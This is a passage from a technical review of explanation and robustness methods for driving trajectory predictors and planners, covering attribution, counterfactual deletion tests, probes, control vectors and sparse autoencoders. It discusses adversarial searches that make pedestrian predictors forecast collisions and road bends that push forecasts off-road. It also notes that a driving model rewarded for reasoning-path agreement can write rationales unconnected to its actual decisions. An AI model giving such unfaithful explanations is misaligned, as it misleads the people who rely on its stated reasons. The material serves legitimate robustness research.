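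Removing one object at a time remains popular because it takes little compute and is easy to explain. *What Do They See?* (2026) applies it to vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and output the car's own path. The method erases each object from the image in turn, runs the model again and ranks the objects by how far the average of the predicted paths moves. Using the average makes the ranking less sensitive to random sampling, but it can hide a real effect. If an obstacle makes the model predict a swerve of 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right with equal probability, the average path still goes straight ahead, as it would without the obstacle.

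Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, add one object to an empty road instead of removing one from the full scene. In their example, an automated car is waiting to turn left at a T-junction because two vehicles are approaching. Removing only one of them changes nothing, as with B and P, so a method based on removal would classify both as irrelevant. Adding either one to an empty junction makes the car stop, so both count as relevant.

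One study measured an object's relevance as the average distance between the path the car planned on the empty road and the path it planned with the object there. Autoware, an open-source driving system, planned the paths at one simulated T-junction. In one case, a vehicle about to turn across the car's path had a relevance of 6.1 m. Another vehicle, which stopped and gave way, had a relevance of zero, although people who annotated similar scenes for an earlier dataset would have labelled it as important.

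Calculating a new plan for every object takes Autoware about 160 milliseconds. Lusvarghi and colleagues therefore trained a second model on 10,000 simulated scenes to estimate each object's relevance directly, which takes 0.9 milliseconds per object. Its typical error was 0.5 m, on a scale that went up to 10.4 m. The second model has no access to the planner's internal computations, so the accuracy of its estimates depends entirely on how well it fits the measured relevances.

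Lusvarghi and colleagues claim that adding objects to an empty scene removes all confounding, but this method has the opposite weakness to removal, because it can miss objects that matter only in combination. Suppose car A would overtake car B, but an oncoming car, C, prevents it. If A is alone on the road, adding C has no effect, because A stays in its lane. Adding only B makes A pull out. A brakes only when both are present, so the method would count C as irrelevant even though C is why A brakes instead of overtaking. The researchers leave such joint effects for future work.

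Each object's behavior also still reflects the original scene, because the researchers gave the planner the object's future path from the full simulation. A vehicle that slowed down because of another vehicle ahead presumably slows down on the empty road too. All their measurements concern a planner's choice of its own path, so the relevances they report are not evidence about any predictor. The same procedure could be applied to a predictor by putting A on an empty road and adding B or P.

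### Gradients

All these methods run the model again with whole objects missing. Gradient methods instead calculate how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. A single calculation covers every number in the input, but the result can be misleading. Suppose a model predicts braking of 0.5 m/s² for each metre per second of closing speed, up to a maximum of 2 m/s². In the opening scene, A is closing on B at 5 m/s, so the prediction is at its maximum. A slightly different closing speed would not change the prediction, so the gradient is zero, even though the closing speed is the whole reason for the braking.

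Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoid this by following a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and averaging the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1.

F is the output to be explained. If the baseline is a closing speed of zero and the actual closing speed is 5 m/s, the gradient is 0.5 up to 4 m/s and zero after that. Its average over the whole range is 0.4, and 0.4 × 5 = 2 m/s², which is all of the predicted braking. As with Shapley values, the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. The number of calculations depends on the number of points used along the line from the baseline to the actual input, not on the number of inputs.

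Choosing a baseline is as hard as choosing how to remove an input. In *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to VectorNet and used the negative squared error as F. They set the type of each road user or line to zero, but added random noise to positions, speeds and headings, because a speed of zero would mean that the car had stopped. Halfway between this baseline and the real input, P's type is half pedestrian and half zero, and its speed is off by half the added noise. The network was not trained on such inputs, but its gradients there count towards the score. Each score also includes the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′, so a different noise level would probably change the results.

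Lu and colleagues trained VectorNet on one type of road at a time and tested it on another. At an American junction without traffic lights, a model trained on a Chinese motorway missed the final position in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for a model trained on a roundabout. For the motorway model, 68 per cent of the attribution went to the target's history, 28 per cent to other road users and 4 per cent to the map. For the roundabout model, the shares were 58, 26 and 16 per cent. Lu and colleagues conclude that the motorway model failed because it disregarded the map.

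This is a reasonable hypothesis, since a motorway gives a model little reason to learn about junctions, but two models are weak evidence for it. Some of the individual scenes also complicate it. In one, another forecast from a motorway-trained model went wrong at a junction even though the stop lines and other markings there had high scores. The model's training data contained no such lines, and it apparently used them badly. The pictures of these scenes show the absolute size of each score, so a line that made the forecast worse looks the same as one that improved it. Lu and colleagues caution that the method can't explain how the model gets from correlations to causal relationships.

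Attribution maps don't explain why an input matters, so readers may supply a reason themselves. *SCOUT* (2021), an early graph-based predictor, used integrated gradients to score each neighbour. Its developers suggested that some cars had high scores because the model treated them as the edge of the road, which may be true but needs a separate test. *TuringPAI* (2026) contains similar maps for a system that plans a path from seven camera views. The maps highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near a crossing, and one version of the system has less attribution on sky and buildings than the other, which the developers describe as a qualitative difference. Jost and colleagues are more sceptical of gradient maps in general and cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which some methods produced much the same map whatever the network had learned. One can check for this by randomising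 the network's weights and seeing whether the highlighted objects change.

### Causes in the network and causes in traffic

An engineer can test whether B's track improves a network's forecast for A by deleting the track and rerunning the model. A positive result is easily mistaken for evidence that B makes A brake, which is a claim about the driver and can't be tested by rerunning the model.

Makansi and colleagues relate their Shapley values to Granger causality, an idea from economics. Clive Granger proposed in 1969 that one series of events causes another if its past helps to predict the other, beyond what the other's own past and all remaining information provide. The Shapley values similarly measure whether a neighbour's past improves a prediction. However, Makansi and colleagues alter the input of one trained model, while Granger's test compares separate predictors fitted with and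 without the series in question. Shapley values also average over selections of the other information, while Granger's test always keeps all of it.

Granger's reasoning is valid only under three assumptions. Influences must take some time to act, no hidden factor may affect both series, and the predictor must use all the information in the past. The second assumption often fails on the road. Suppose a traffic light turns red and the model's input, like LaneGCN's, doesn't include traffic lights. B's driver brakes for the light, and A's driver brakes for it a moment later. B's braking then helps predict A's, so B gets a high score, even though A would have braked without B.

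The third assumption fails whenever a model has not learned an influence that exists, so a low score is weak evidence that drivers ignore one another. A high score is somewhat better evidence of an influence, if no hidden factor is involved. Makansi and colleagues warn that even then, the size of the score may not measure the strength of the influence. Earlier theoretical work had shown that leaving a factor out can give the wrong strength, and that replacing it with random values is safer. Makansi and colleagues tried random replacement on the basketball data by swapping each neighbour for random players from other games, and the scores changed only slightly.

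## Testing predictors on altered scenes

Attribution measures how much a forecast depends on an input, but not whether it should depend on it that much. If deleting a parked car moves the forecast for another road user by 2 m, the attribution score is the same whether the parked car was about to pull out or stood behind a fence. Researchers test whether the dependence is sensible by changing a scene in a way that should have a known effect on the forecast, then checking whether the forecast changes accordingly.

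It is hard to know how deleting B should change the prediction for A, because nobody can replay the recording without B to see whether A's driver would still have braked. But if a road user did not influence A, A's recorded path is still the correct prediction after that road user is deleted.

### Deleting road users who don't matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to Waymo's recordings. The target agent was always the automated car that made the recording, because the labellers saw each scene through its sensors.

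Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user (car, cyclist or pedestrian) who would influence a human driver, including any likely to do something the driver would have to respond to. They also marked doubtful cases, and one vote was enough to count a road user as relevant. Roelofs and colleagues chose these rules because deleting a road user who mattered would spoil the test, while keeping one who didn't would do little harm. Even so, only 13 per cent of the road users in an average scene counted as relevant. These were 28 m from the autonomous vehicle on average, compared with 49 m for all road users.

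The tests covered six versions of three predictors, MultiPath++, Scene Transformer and Wayformer. The table shows the results for one version of MultiPath++, which had a minADE of 0.376 m on the unaltered scenes.

| Deleted from the scene | minADE afterwards (m) | Average size of the change (m) | Scenes that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All irrelevant neighbours | 0.395 | 0.141 | 43.0% |
| Some irrelevant neighbours, as many as there were relevant ones | 0.378 | 0.062 | 49.6% |
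| All stationary neighbours | 0.387 | 0.094 | 51.0% |
| All relevant neighbours | 0.425 | 0.153 | 42.7% |

The third column gives the average size of the change in error, whether the forecast got better or worse. If the error rises by 0.3 m in one scene and falls by 0.3 m in another, minADE stays the same, but the average size of the change is 0.3 m. Roelofs and colleagues deleted all irrelevant neighbours and found changes of 25 to 38 per cent of the original error, depending on the model. These figures do not measure lost accuracy, since minADE itself rose by only 2 to 8 per cent.

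Removing the irrelevant neighbours changed the error by 0.1 m or less in most scenes. In a small share, the error changed by more than 1 m, and occasionally by as much as 8 m. In one of these scenes, MultiPath++ forecast right turns in the middle of a straight road after the removal. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models partly infer where the road is from other road users, even though the map is in the input.

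Another possible cause is that deleting all irrelevant neighbours removes most of the traffic, and the training data may have included few such empty roads. To allow for this, the second row of the table shows the results of deleting fewer of them. The average change over the six versions was 0.051 m, compared with 0.145 m for deleting the same number of relevant neighbours. So the models responded more to the neighbours that people considered relevant. However, those neighbours were also closer, and a model that simply responded to everyone nearby would show a similar difference.

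Retraining helped somewhat. Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted stationary road users during training, which required no labels. For one version of MultiPath++, this reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 m and minADE on unaltered scenes from 0.900 to 0.819 m. In a separate experiment, they instead deleted neighbours that people had labelled irrelevant, which reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.138 m. But minADE in that experiment fell almost in proportion, so the change fell only from 38 to 37 per cent of the error.

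### Why deleting a relevant neighbour can improve a forecast

In the last row of the table, deleting the neighbours that influenced the driver made the forecast more accurate in 42.7 per cent of scenes, a result Roelofs and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

A predictor that responded correctly to this deletion would have had a higher error. With B gone, it should forecast that A holds its speed, but the error is measured against the recording, in which A still brakes behind B. Roelofs and colleagues included this deletion mainly to check that the models respond to relevant neighbours at all.

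Some of the improvements are probably due to chance, since random shifts would bring the closest path nearer to the true one in roughly half the scenes, and the 42.7 per cent includes improvements as small as a millimetre. Others may come from drivers who did something unexpected. If the model forecasts that A will brake for P but A's driver carries on, deleting P corrects the forecast, even though it was reasonable to expect A to brake.

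To avoid depending on the recorded path, Roelofs and colleagues also compared the forecasts directly. They divided the ground into half-metre squares and counted the squares crossed by both sets of six paths as a share of those crossed by either. This measure leaves out speeds and probabilities, which are important for braking. If A covers 21 m of its lane in one forecast and 30 m in the other, the overlap is 70 per cent, even though A brakes hard in the first and not at all in the second. If the paths stay the same but the probability of braking drops from 0.7 to 0.1, the overlap is 100 per cent.

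### Disputes about the labels

Roelofs and colleagues did not expect labellers to follow chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, for instance, labellers had to mark only the car directly in front. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that this overlooks indirect influences. Suppose P has stepped out in front of B, out of sight of A's driver. P then influences A through B, but a labeller might mark only B.

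This matters less for the deletion test because the test leaves B's recorded track unchanged. If P is removed and B still slows down, A still has to brake, so A's recorded path remains the right answer. The altered scene is only slightly odd, since B brakes even though P is gone.

Their second objection is that neighbours who don't matter individually may matter together. They simulated groups of up to 18 pedestrians with ORCA, a program that moves pedestrians by fixed collision-avoidance rules, then reran the scenes with some of them removed. Removing more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbours often changed the target agent's path.

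But the simulation counted a neighbour as irrelevant if deleting that person alone had little effect. Two people who each block the target's way would both count as irrelevant, just as B and P would if either were enough to make A brake. A human labeller would presumably mark both as relevant. The simulation therefore shows a weakness of single deletions, but not how often the Waymo labels are wrong.

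A simulator can show how deleting a neighbour from a scene actually changes the target's path. If the deletion moves the target's true path by 2 m but its forecast by only 0.5 m, the predictor has underestimated the neighbour's effect by 1.5 m. Rahimi and colleagues measured this error for six predictors. It was 0.02 to 0.05 m for irrelevant neighbours, 0.33 to 0.72 m for those with a direct influence and 0.35 to 0.72 m for those with only an indirect influence. They conclude that predictors are already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours and that underestimating the relevant ones is the greater problem.

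The first half of that conclusion is weaker than the second, because a predictor that ignored all neighbours would have almost no error for irrelevant ones. The most accurate of the six models on unaltered scenes, with an average path error of 0.24 m, also had the largest errors for relevant neighbours. Accuracy on unaltered scenes therefore did not reliably show whether a model had learned how people influence one another.

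Rahimi and colleagues then used the simulated effects to train AutoBots, one of the six. Suppose deleting neighbour i changes the target's true path less than deleting neighbour j. Let dᵢ and dⱼ be the distances by which the two deletions move the network's embedding of the scene. The extra loss is

max(0, dᵢ − dⱼ + m),

where m is a small margin. The loss is zero only if deleting j moves the embedding by at least m more than deleting i does. With this loss on simulated pedestrians and the ordinary loss on recorded basketball players, the average error for the players fell from 0.562 to 0.544 m. That is a small gain, though deleting irrelevant neighbours during training had made the error slightly worse, at 0.569 m. The loss constrains the embedding and not the forecast, so the decoder still has to learn to use the difference.

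Jost and colleagues object to human labels on the more practical grounds that they are subjective and take too much work for large datasets. They nevertheless used the Waymo labels in their 2026 tests of MTR and EDA, and measured the size of the change as Roelofs and colleagues did.

### Shifting a pedestrian's past by a few centimetres

Some forecasts for an altered scene are clearly wrong even when nobody knows the right path, such as a collision between pedestrians, who rarely walk into one another. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) looked for tiny changes to a pedestrian's observed track that would make a predictor forecast a collision.

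A search program could move each past position given to the predictor by up to 20 cm. It calculated how to shift the positions to bring a pedestrian's predicted path closer to a neighbour's, made a small shift and ran the predictor again. It repeated this up to 100 times, stopping early if the two predicted positions were within 20 cm of each other at any moment. The program also learned which neighbour and which moment to target, since the nearest neighbour isn't always the easiest to bring into a predicted collision.

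| Predictor | Scenes with a predicted collision | After the search | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

The last two predictors used different data or different preprocessing, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

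These shifts are well within the errors a car's sensors might make. Saadatnejad and colleagues cite average errors of more than 20 cm for methods that locate pedestrians. But the search finds the worst case, and sensor errors aren't chosen to cause collisions, so random shifts are a better guide to ordinary driving. When the researchers shifted the positions at random by an average of 20 cm, D-Pool's collision rate rose from 7.3 to 17.6 per cent, which is still worrying but far below 88 per cent.

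The altered tracks are also jagged, because nothing in the search keeps them smooth. Fitting a smooth curve to each track before it reached the predictor reduced D-Pool's rate from 88.0 to 61.6 per cent. When the search took this smoothing into account, the rate rose to 72.0 per cent, so most of the vulnerability remains even when the tracks are smooth.

Saadatnejad and colleagues found that the predictors depended too heavily on the last observed position, and that the search made its largest shifts near the end of the track. With positions 0.4 s apart, moving the last one by 5 cm changes the pedestrian's apparent speed by 12.5 cm/s, which adds up to 60 cm over 4.8 s. Constant-velocity extrapolation would shift by the same amount, so it is reasonable for this pedestrian's forecast to change, but the predictor should then adjust at least one of the two pedestrians' forecasts to keep them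 apart, and it doesn't.

However, the networks had learned some collision avoidance. In one scene, Saadatnejad and colleagues made the search treat the neighbours' forecasts as fixed. The search failed to cause a collision because the network changed its forecasts for the neighbours in response to the altered track.

Shifts found for one network often caused collisions in another's predictions. Those found for Social LSTM gave D-Pool a collision rate of 88.4 per cent. The social force model never exceeded 1.3 per cent, because its equation includes repulsion between people. This is good evidence that a structural prior can prevent a particular failure. However, all the shifts tested were found for the networks, and a search aimed at the social force model itself might have caused more collisions.

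They also retrained D-Pool on altered tracks. Retraining cut the collision rate from 37.3 to 14.7 per cent when the search could move each position by at most 3 cm. On unaltered tracks, the collision rate fell from 7.3 to 6.5 per cent, but the average error rose from 0.57 to 0.60 m. Retraining with random noise hardly helped, so the benefit came from the search.

### Bending the road

Replacing the straight road ahead of A with a bend can reveal whether a predictor uses the map or only continues past motion. Checking whether the forecast leaves the road doesn't require a recorded future.

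In 2022, Bahari and colleagues published a method that automatically adds bends to recorded scenes and searches for bends that make a predictor forecast that the car will leave the road. It found such bends in most of the scenes they tried. Retraining on altered scenes made these forecasts less common but did not eliminate them. Similarly, Rahimi and Alahi's off-road losses helped less on scenes with artificial turns than on ordinary ones.

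Such a failure matters only if the altered scene could occur. At 10 m/s, a bend with a radius of 40 m requires a sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s², which a car can easily manage. A radius of 10 m requires 10 m/s², about the limit of a car's tyres. If the sharper bend begins directly in front of A, no forecast can be right, because A can neither follow the road at this speed nor stop in time. Bahari and colleagues therefore apply physical constraints to the scenes they generate.

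A drivable bend may still not fit the rest of the scene. Drivers slow down before a sharp bend, but A's track was recorded on a straight road and may show no slowing. The predictor then receives a map with a bend and a track that suggests a straight road. A driver who hasn't noticed the bend might produce the same combination, so the test is still meaningful, but it is harder than predicting A's path at most real bends. A fair test would also adjust A's speed on the approach.

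### Asking for an answer and a path

Vision-language-action models can answer questions in words as well as plan the automated car's own path, so researchers can ask a model what would happen if something in the scene were different and compare its answer with the path it plans. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) did this with scenes from nuScenes, testing ten driving models and three general models that accept images and text.

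The benchmark has 7,285 questions. Some are about what is affecting the car now, and others are about what would have happened if, say, the green light had been red. They also distinguish things that affect the car now from things that soon could and things that are merely visible. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb, like P, would typically belong to the second group. For 1,000 questions in which the change should affect the car's behaviour, the models also had to output a path.

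The reference paths can't be recordings, because the altered scenes never happened. A language model planned the paths point by point, while software checked each point for collisions, position in the lane and feasible motion. A language model also drafted the descriptions of what influences what in each scene. People reviewed all the descriptions and corrected 46 per cent. In a later check of 365 questions, an independent annotator disagreed with three of the benchmark's answers.

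The table shows how often seven of the models answered correctly across all questions and how their paths changed when the question described a different situation. In the remaining cases, the path changed in the wrong way or the result was unclear.

| Model | Correct answers | Path changed appropriately | Path hardly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, a general model | 66.0% | 14.9% | 24.5% |
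| Orion | 57.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 20.1% | 42.0% |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 3.9% | 89.0% |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 48.7% | 17.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 16.8% | 34.0% |

WiseAD answered fewer questions correctly than the 45.8 per cent expected from random guessing, yet it changed its path appropriately more than twice as often as any other model. Orion answered more than half the questions correctly but almost never changed its path.

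Chembu and colleagues also report a correlation of only about −0.1 between a model's answer accuracy and the error of its paths in the original scenes, and conclude that language and planning are statistically decoupled. This is weak evidence, because with 13 models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5.

Comparing a model's answer with its path for the same question is more informative. For Alpamayo-1.5, the evaluation flagged an answer mismatch in 57 per cent of the 1,000 cases. Chembu and colleagues take this to mean that the model's path can shift in the right direction even when its verbal answer disagrees. Someone who relied on such an answer to predict the car's behaviour would often be wrong.

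The benchmark tests whether words can change the path, since only the question mentioned a red light and the images still showed a green one. These results therefore don't show that the models would drive through a real red light. Deleting a road user from a predictor's input, by contrast, changes the evidence the forecast is based on.

In a smaller experiment, Chembu and colleagues replaced the reasoning that a model writes before it outputs a path. The scene showed the car accelerating through a green light. They gave each model five replacement texts, calling in turn for caution, an emergency stop, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo-1.5 planned nearly the same path every time. OpenREAD, another driving model, did the same until the researchers hid the camera images, and then its paths began to differ.

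This test used only one scene, and several of the texts contradicted the images. A model that keeps going when the text wrongly says the light is red may be behaving sensibly. A better test would use texts that all fit the scene but recommend different actions, such as waiting behind a parked lorry or overtaking it. However, removing the text also made little difference to either model's path when the images and the car's past motion were available, so neither model needed its written reasons to plan its path in this scene.

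Alpamayo's developers rewarded it during training for paths that matched its written reasoning. A model can learn to earn this reward by writing reasons that suit the path it would output anyway. The path then doesn't depend on the text, so agreement between the two is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

The written reasons could be accurate even if the path doesn't depend on them. The same internal signal for the pedestrian might lead the model both to write "pedestrian ahead" and to brake. Changing the text would not reveal this, because the signal would stay the same. Testing it requires changing the signal itself and checking whether both the words and the path change.

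## Looking inside trained predictors

Any internal signal a network has for a pedestrian must be in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A modern predictor has a hundred or more of these for each road user, and none is labeled with what it represents. To interpret them, researchers test whether a property such as speed can be read from the activations, shift the activations in a chosen direction to see how the forecast changes, or split them into simpler features.

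### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates one property from a trained network's activations. Let h be the list of activations for car A. A probe for the speed at which A is closing on B computes

ŝ = w·h + b,

where w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (w·hᵢ + b − sᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

over many scenes i with known closing speeds sᵢ. The second term discourages large weights, which could let the probe fit chance patterns. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a category such as "turning left", the probe computes one score per category and picks the highest.

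The probe must be simple for its success to mean much. A large network could compute the closing speed from almost any activations that preserve the two tracks, but a weighted sum can do so only if the activations already encode it linearly.

Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, fitted probes to three transformer-based predictors, RedMotion, Wayformer and HPTR, using recordings from Argoverse 2 and Waymo. They sorted motion into categories that people have words for:

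| Property | Categories |
|---|---|
| Speed | Backwards, low (under 25 km/h), moderate (25 to 50 km/h), high |
| Direction | Stationary, straight, left, right; a turn is a total change of heading above 15° |
| Acceleration | Decelerating, constant, accelerating; the limits are 0.9 and 1.1 times the distance covered at the initial speed |
| Type | Road user types such as pedestrian and vehicle |

If A brakes from 10 m/s at 2 m/s², it covers 16 m in two seconds instead of 20. The ratio is 0.8, so A counts as decelerating.

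For RedMotion, the probe identified the speed category correctly in 94.5 per cent of cases on Waymo's recordings and 75.3 per cent on Argoverse 2, with tracks of the same length. A probe that always predicted "low" would be right for 62 per cent of Waymo's examples. Taş and Wagner interpret the high accuracies as a sign of neural collapse, in which the activations for each category gather tightly around their average. Their more direct measure compares the spread within categories with the distance between them, and is zero under full collapse. It was 0.95 on Waymo and 2.46 on Argoverse 2, so the categories still overlapped considerably.

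The predictors also receive speed and acceleration as inputs, so it isn't surprising that a probe can find them a few layers later. In RedMotion and Wayformer, the probed activations came from a stage that processes one road user's motion at a time. Those activations could contain A's speed but nothing about how A responds to B or P.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving models for information about surrounding vehicles. To account for information already present in the input, it fits a second probe to the raw input and reports only the difference between the two probes' results. For a model trained on 100 scenes, this difference was only weakly related to how close each vehicle would later come. With more training data, the model filtered out clearly irrelevant vehicles, but it still responded to nearby vehicles that were moving away as well as those coming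 closer.

Probes can also succeed at early layers, long before the network has finished computing the trajectory. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) reports that, in a vision-language-action model for driving, a probe could decode the navigation command from the first hidden layer with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. By about the fifteenth layer, the error of the planned path had typically fallen only half as far as it eventually would. The command hardly varied in emergency-braking scenes, so the probe's accuracy there was uninformative.

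A probe can be useful even if the network never uses the information the probe finds. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) applies probes to diffusion planners while they are still generating several candidate paths. The probe estimates which candidate will be best, and the planner then completes only that one. But explaining a forecast requires knowing what information the network uses. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) therefore adds activation patching to its probes, copying activations from one input into the network's run on another. In the opening scene, an engineer could run the predictor with and without P and copy A's activations from the first run into the second. If the forecast changes from holding speed to braking, those activations carry the influence of P.

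### Control vectors

A control vector is a direction along which researchers shift the activations while the network is running:

h′ = h + τv.

The vector v sets the direction and τ the strength. The simplest way to find v for speed is to subtract the average activations for slow road users from those for fast ones. *Line of Sight* (2025) uses this method on models that describe images, because a probe alone can find directions that have no effect on the output. Taş and Wagner instead calculated many differences between activations from opposite categories and used their first principal component, the direction in which the differences vary most. They fitted vectors from low to high speed, decelerating to accelerating, left to right, and pedestrian to vehicle.

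In one scene at a junction, a strength of −20 on the acceleration vector made the predictor forecast hard braking, and a strength of 100 produced moderate acceleration. In another scene, raising the speed also changed the predicted route so that it still fitted the lanes. Stretching the finished path could not have done this, so the later layers had apparently combined the altered speed with the map. For speed changes of up to 50 per cent on Waymo's recordings, the change was almost proportional to τ, with a correlation of 0.988.

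The vector worked much less well on Argoverse 2, where it could not reduce the predicted speed by more than 3 per cent. Taş and Wagner conclude that a vector needs categories that a probe can separate well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds a similar link in text models but cautions that it is only a correlation. Noisy labels could also have contributed to the weak result on Argoverse 2. By Taş and Wagner's definitions, 24 per cent of its examples were moving backwards, compared with 4 per cent in Waymo's data. The higher figure seems implausible, and tracking errors may have given many parked cars a slightly negative speed.

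The vectors also don't seem to represent separate properties. The speed and acceleration vectors were only 11.5° apart, and the acceleration and pedestrian-to-vehicle vectors only 6.8°, whereas two random directions in the space of 128 activations would usually be close to 90° apart. Taş and Wagner expected this similarity because vehicles tend to be faster than pedestrians. But making A "more of a vehicle" is then almost the same operation as making it accelerate, so we can't tell from a faster forecast which of the two the network represents.

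Using the direction vector to push a left-turning car strongly to the right also had an odd effect, as the model predicted that the car would stand still. The paper's suggested explanation is that the vector cancelled the left turn in the car's past and left a track that looked stationary. The speed vector also depended on how slow and fast were defined. Fitting it to road users below 25 km/h and above 50 km/h gave a correlation of 0.993 between strength and speed change, while using 25 to 50 km/h as the slow category gave only 0.355. If speed were a single straight direction in the activations, both fits should have given a high correlation.

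Taş and Wagner also tested whether a control vector could correct forecasts for unusually slow traffic. They altered Waymo's recordings so that every road user kept its real past but covered only the first half of its real future path in the same time.

| Strength τ | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Missed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 3.27 | 4.62 | 58% |
| −30 | 1.69 | 2.87 | 22% |
| −50 | 1.17 | 1.80 | 24% |
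| −70 | 1.81 | 2.04 | 30% |

The researchers chose a strength of −50 because they knew that the traffic had slowed by half and had already measured which strength halves the predicted speed. A programmer with the same knowledge could play each forecast at half speed without changing the activations. The test is good evidence that the vector controls predicted speed, but the network didn't detect the slowdown on its own.

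### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and control vectors require someone to choose the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for features without such a list. It is based on the idea that networks represent more features than they have activations, so each activation takes part in several unrelated features. The autoencoder rewrites the activations x as a few active features from a large dictionary:

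z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x)), x̂ = W_dec z.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength in z. If only "left turn" and "car ahead" were active, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, x̂ would be 0.8 times the first direction plus 0.3 times the second. Training minimises

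‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with little activity and never mentions traffic or human concepts, so any meaning has to be found afterwards.

Taş and Wagner used a sparse autoencoder to refine their control vectors, but it raised the correlation for speed only from 0.988 to 0.993. In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (2025), Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues used one to examine a predictor's features individually. They trained a Wayformer with half the usual number of layers and half the usual hidden size on the nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and Shifts datasets. The autoencoder's input was the scene embedding that the encoder passes to the decoder. This embedding combines the target's history, its neighbours, the map and the traffic signals.

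The autoencoder's dictionary had 49,152 features, of which 128 could be active at a time. Only 26,999 were ever active after training. To see how much information the autoencoder lost, Motzkus and colleagues passed its reconstruction to the predictor's decoder in place of the original embedding. This moved the forecasts by 0.26 m on average, while the predictor's usual error against the road user's true path was 1.35 m.

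That is a fairly small shift, but the measure can understate it because it compares the original model's most probable path with only the closest of the paths predicted from the reconstruction. Like minADE, it also ignores changes in the paths' probabilities. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Interpretability* that, in an image model, the features most important for reconstruction were not necessarily the most useful for the task.

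To interpret a feature, Motzkus and colleagues looked at the scenes that activated it most strongly. For feature 6958, all the scenes they show contained left turns. When they raised its activation in randomly chosen scenes, the forecasts shifted strongly to the left, whatever the scene. Changing this feature also moved the forecasts much further than changing the other features they compared. They point out that an attacker could exploit this by finding an input that activates the feature.

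Feature 23899 seemed to respond to just one scene, which was interpreted as a sign of overfitting. It is unclear whether the predictor or the autoencoder overfitted. The predictor may have memorised the scene, but an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features can also learn one for an unusual scene that the predictor handles normally. Testing the feature on new recordings of the same place would help distinguish these explanations.

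Motzkus and colleagues caution that the meanings are sometimes ambiguous, that people have to assign them by hand, and that no dataset provides correct labels to check them against. Even "left turn" is an interpretation, because the strongest examples might share a left-hand bend, a turning lane or a track that has already begun to curve. A label based on a handful of pictures doesn't distinguish between these. The feature may also be weakly active in many scenes that nobody looked at.

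### Two studies of planners

In 2026, two studies applied sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models, which plan the automated car's own path and usually receive its route and state as inputs. A "left turn" feature in these models may therefore just repeat an instruction. A predictor of another vehicle's path doesn't receive that vehicle's route as an input, so it has to infer a left turn from evidence in the scene.

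In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) examined GTRS and iPad, two planners that score candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output for each aspect of a path, such as collisions, traffic lights or progress. Motzkus and Bernhard placed an autoencoder just before the scoring step, where each candidate has its own embedding. For GTRS they chose a dictionary of only 256 features, because larger dictionaries tended to memorise scenes and to spread information about the car's own motion over more features.

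Their method distinguishes a feature's activation from its contribution to the score. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active, but it counted against the path that the planner chose, which went straight on. To measure how much each feature influences an output f, they replaced its value with its average over the data:

influence of feature i = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ at its average)|.

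Features for "car ahead" influenced every output, including the one for obeying traffic lights. A car close in front often means a junction or red light is nearby, so the planner had apparently learned to treat it as evidence about the lights. This shortcut could fail when a car has stopped for some other reason. Removing the rear camera from the iPad planner left its features unchanged, which suggests that the planner had learned to do without that camera.

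Three features of GTRS were set to zero in every scene to correct errors. The first had a harmful influence on several outputs, and the other two were closely correlated with it.

| Score (higher is better) | With the autoencoder | With three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
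| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

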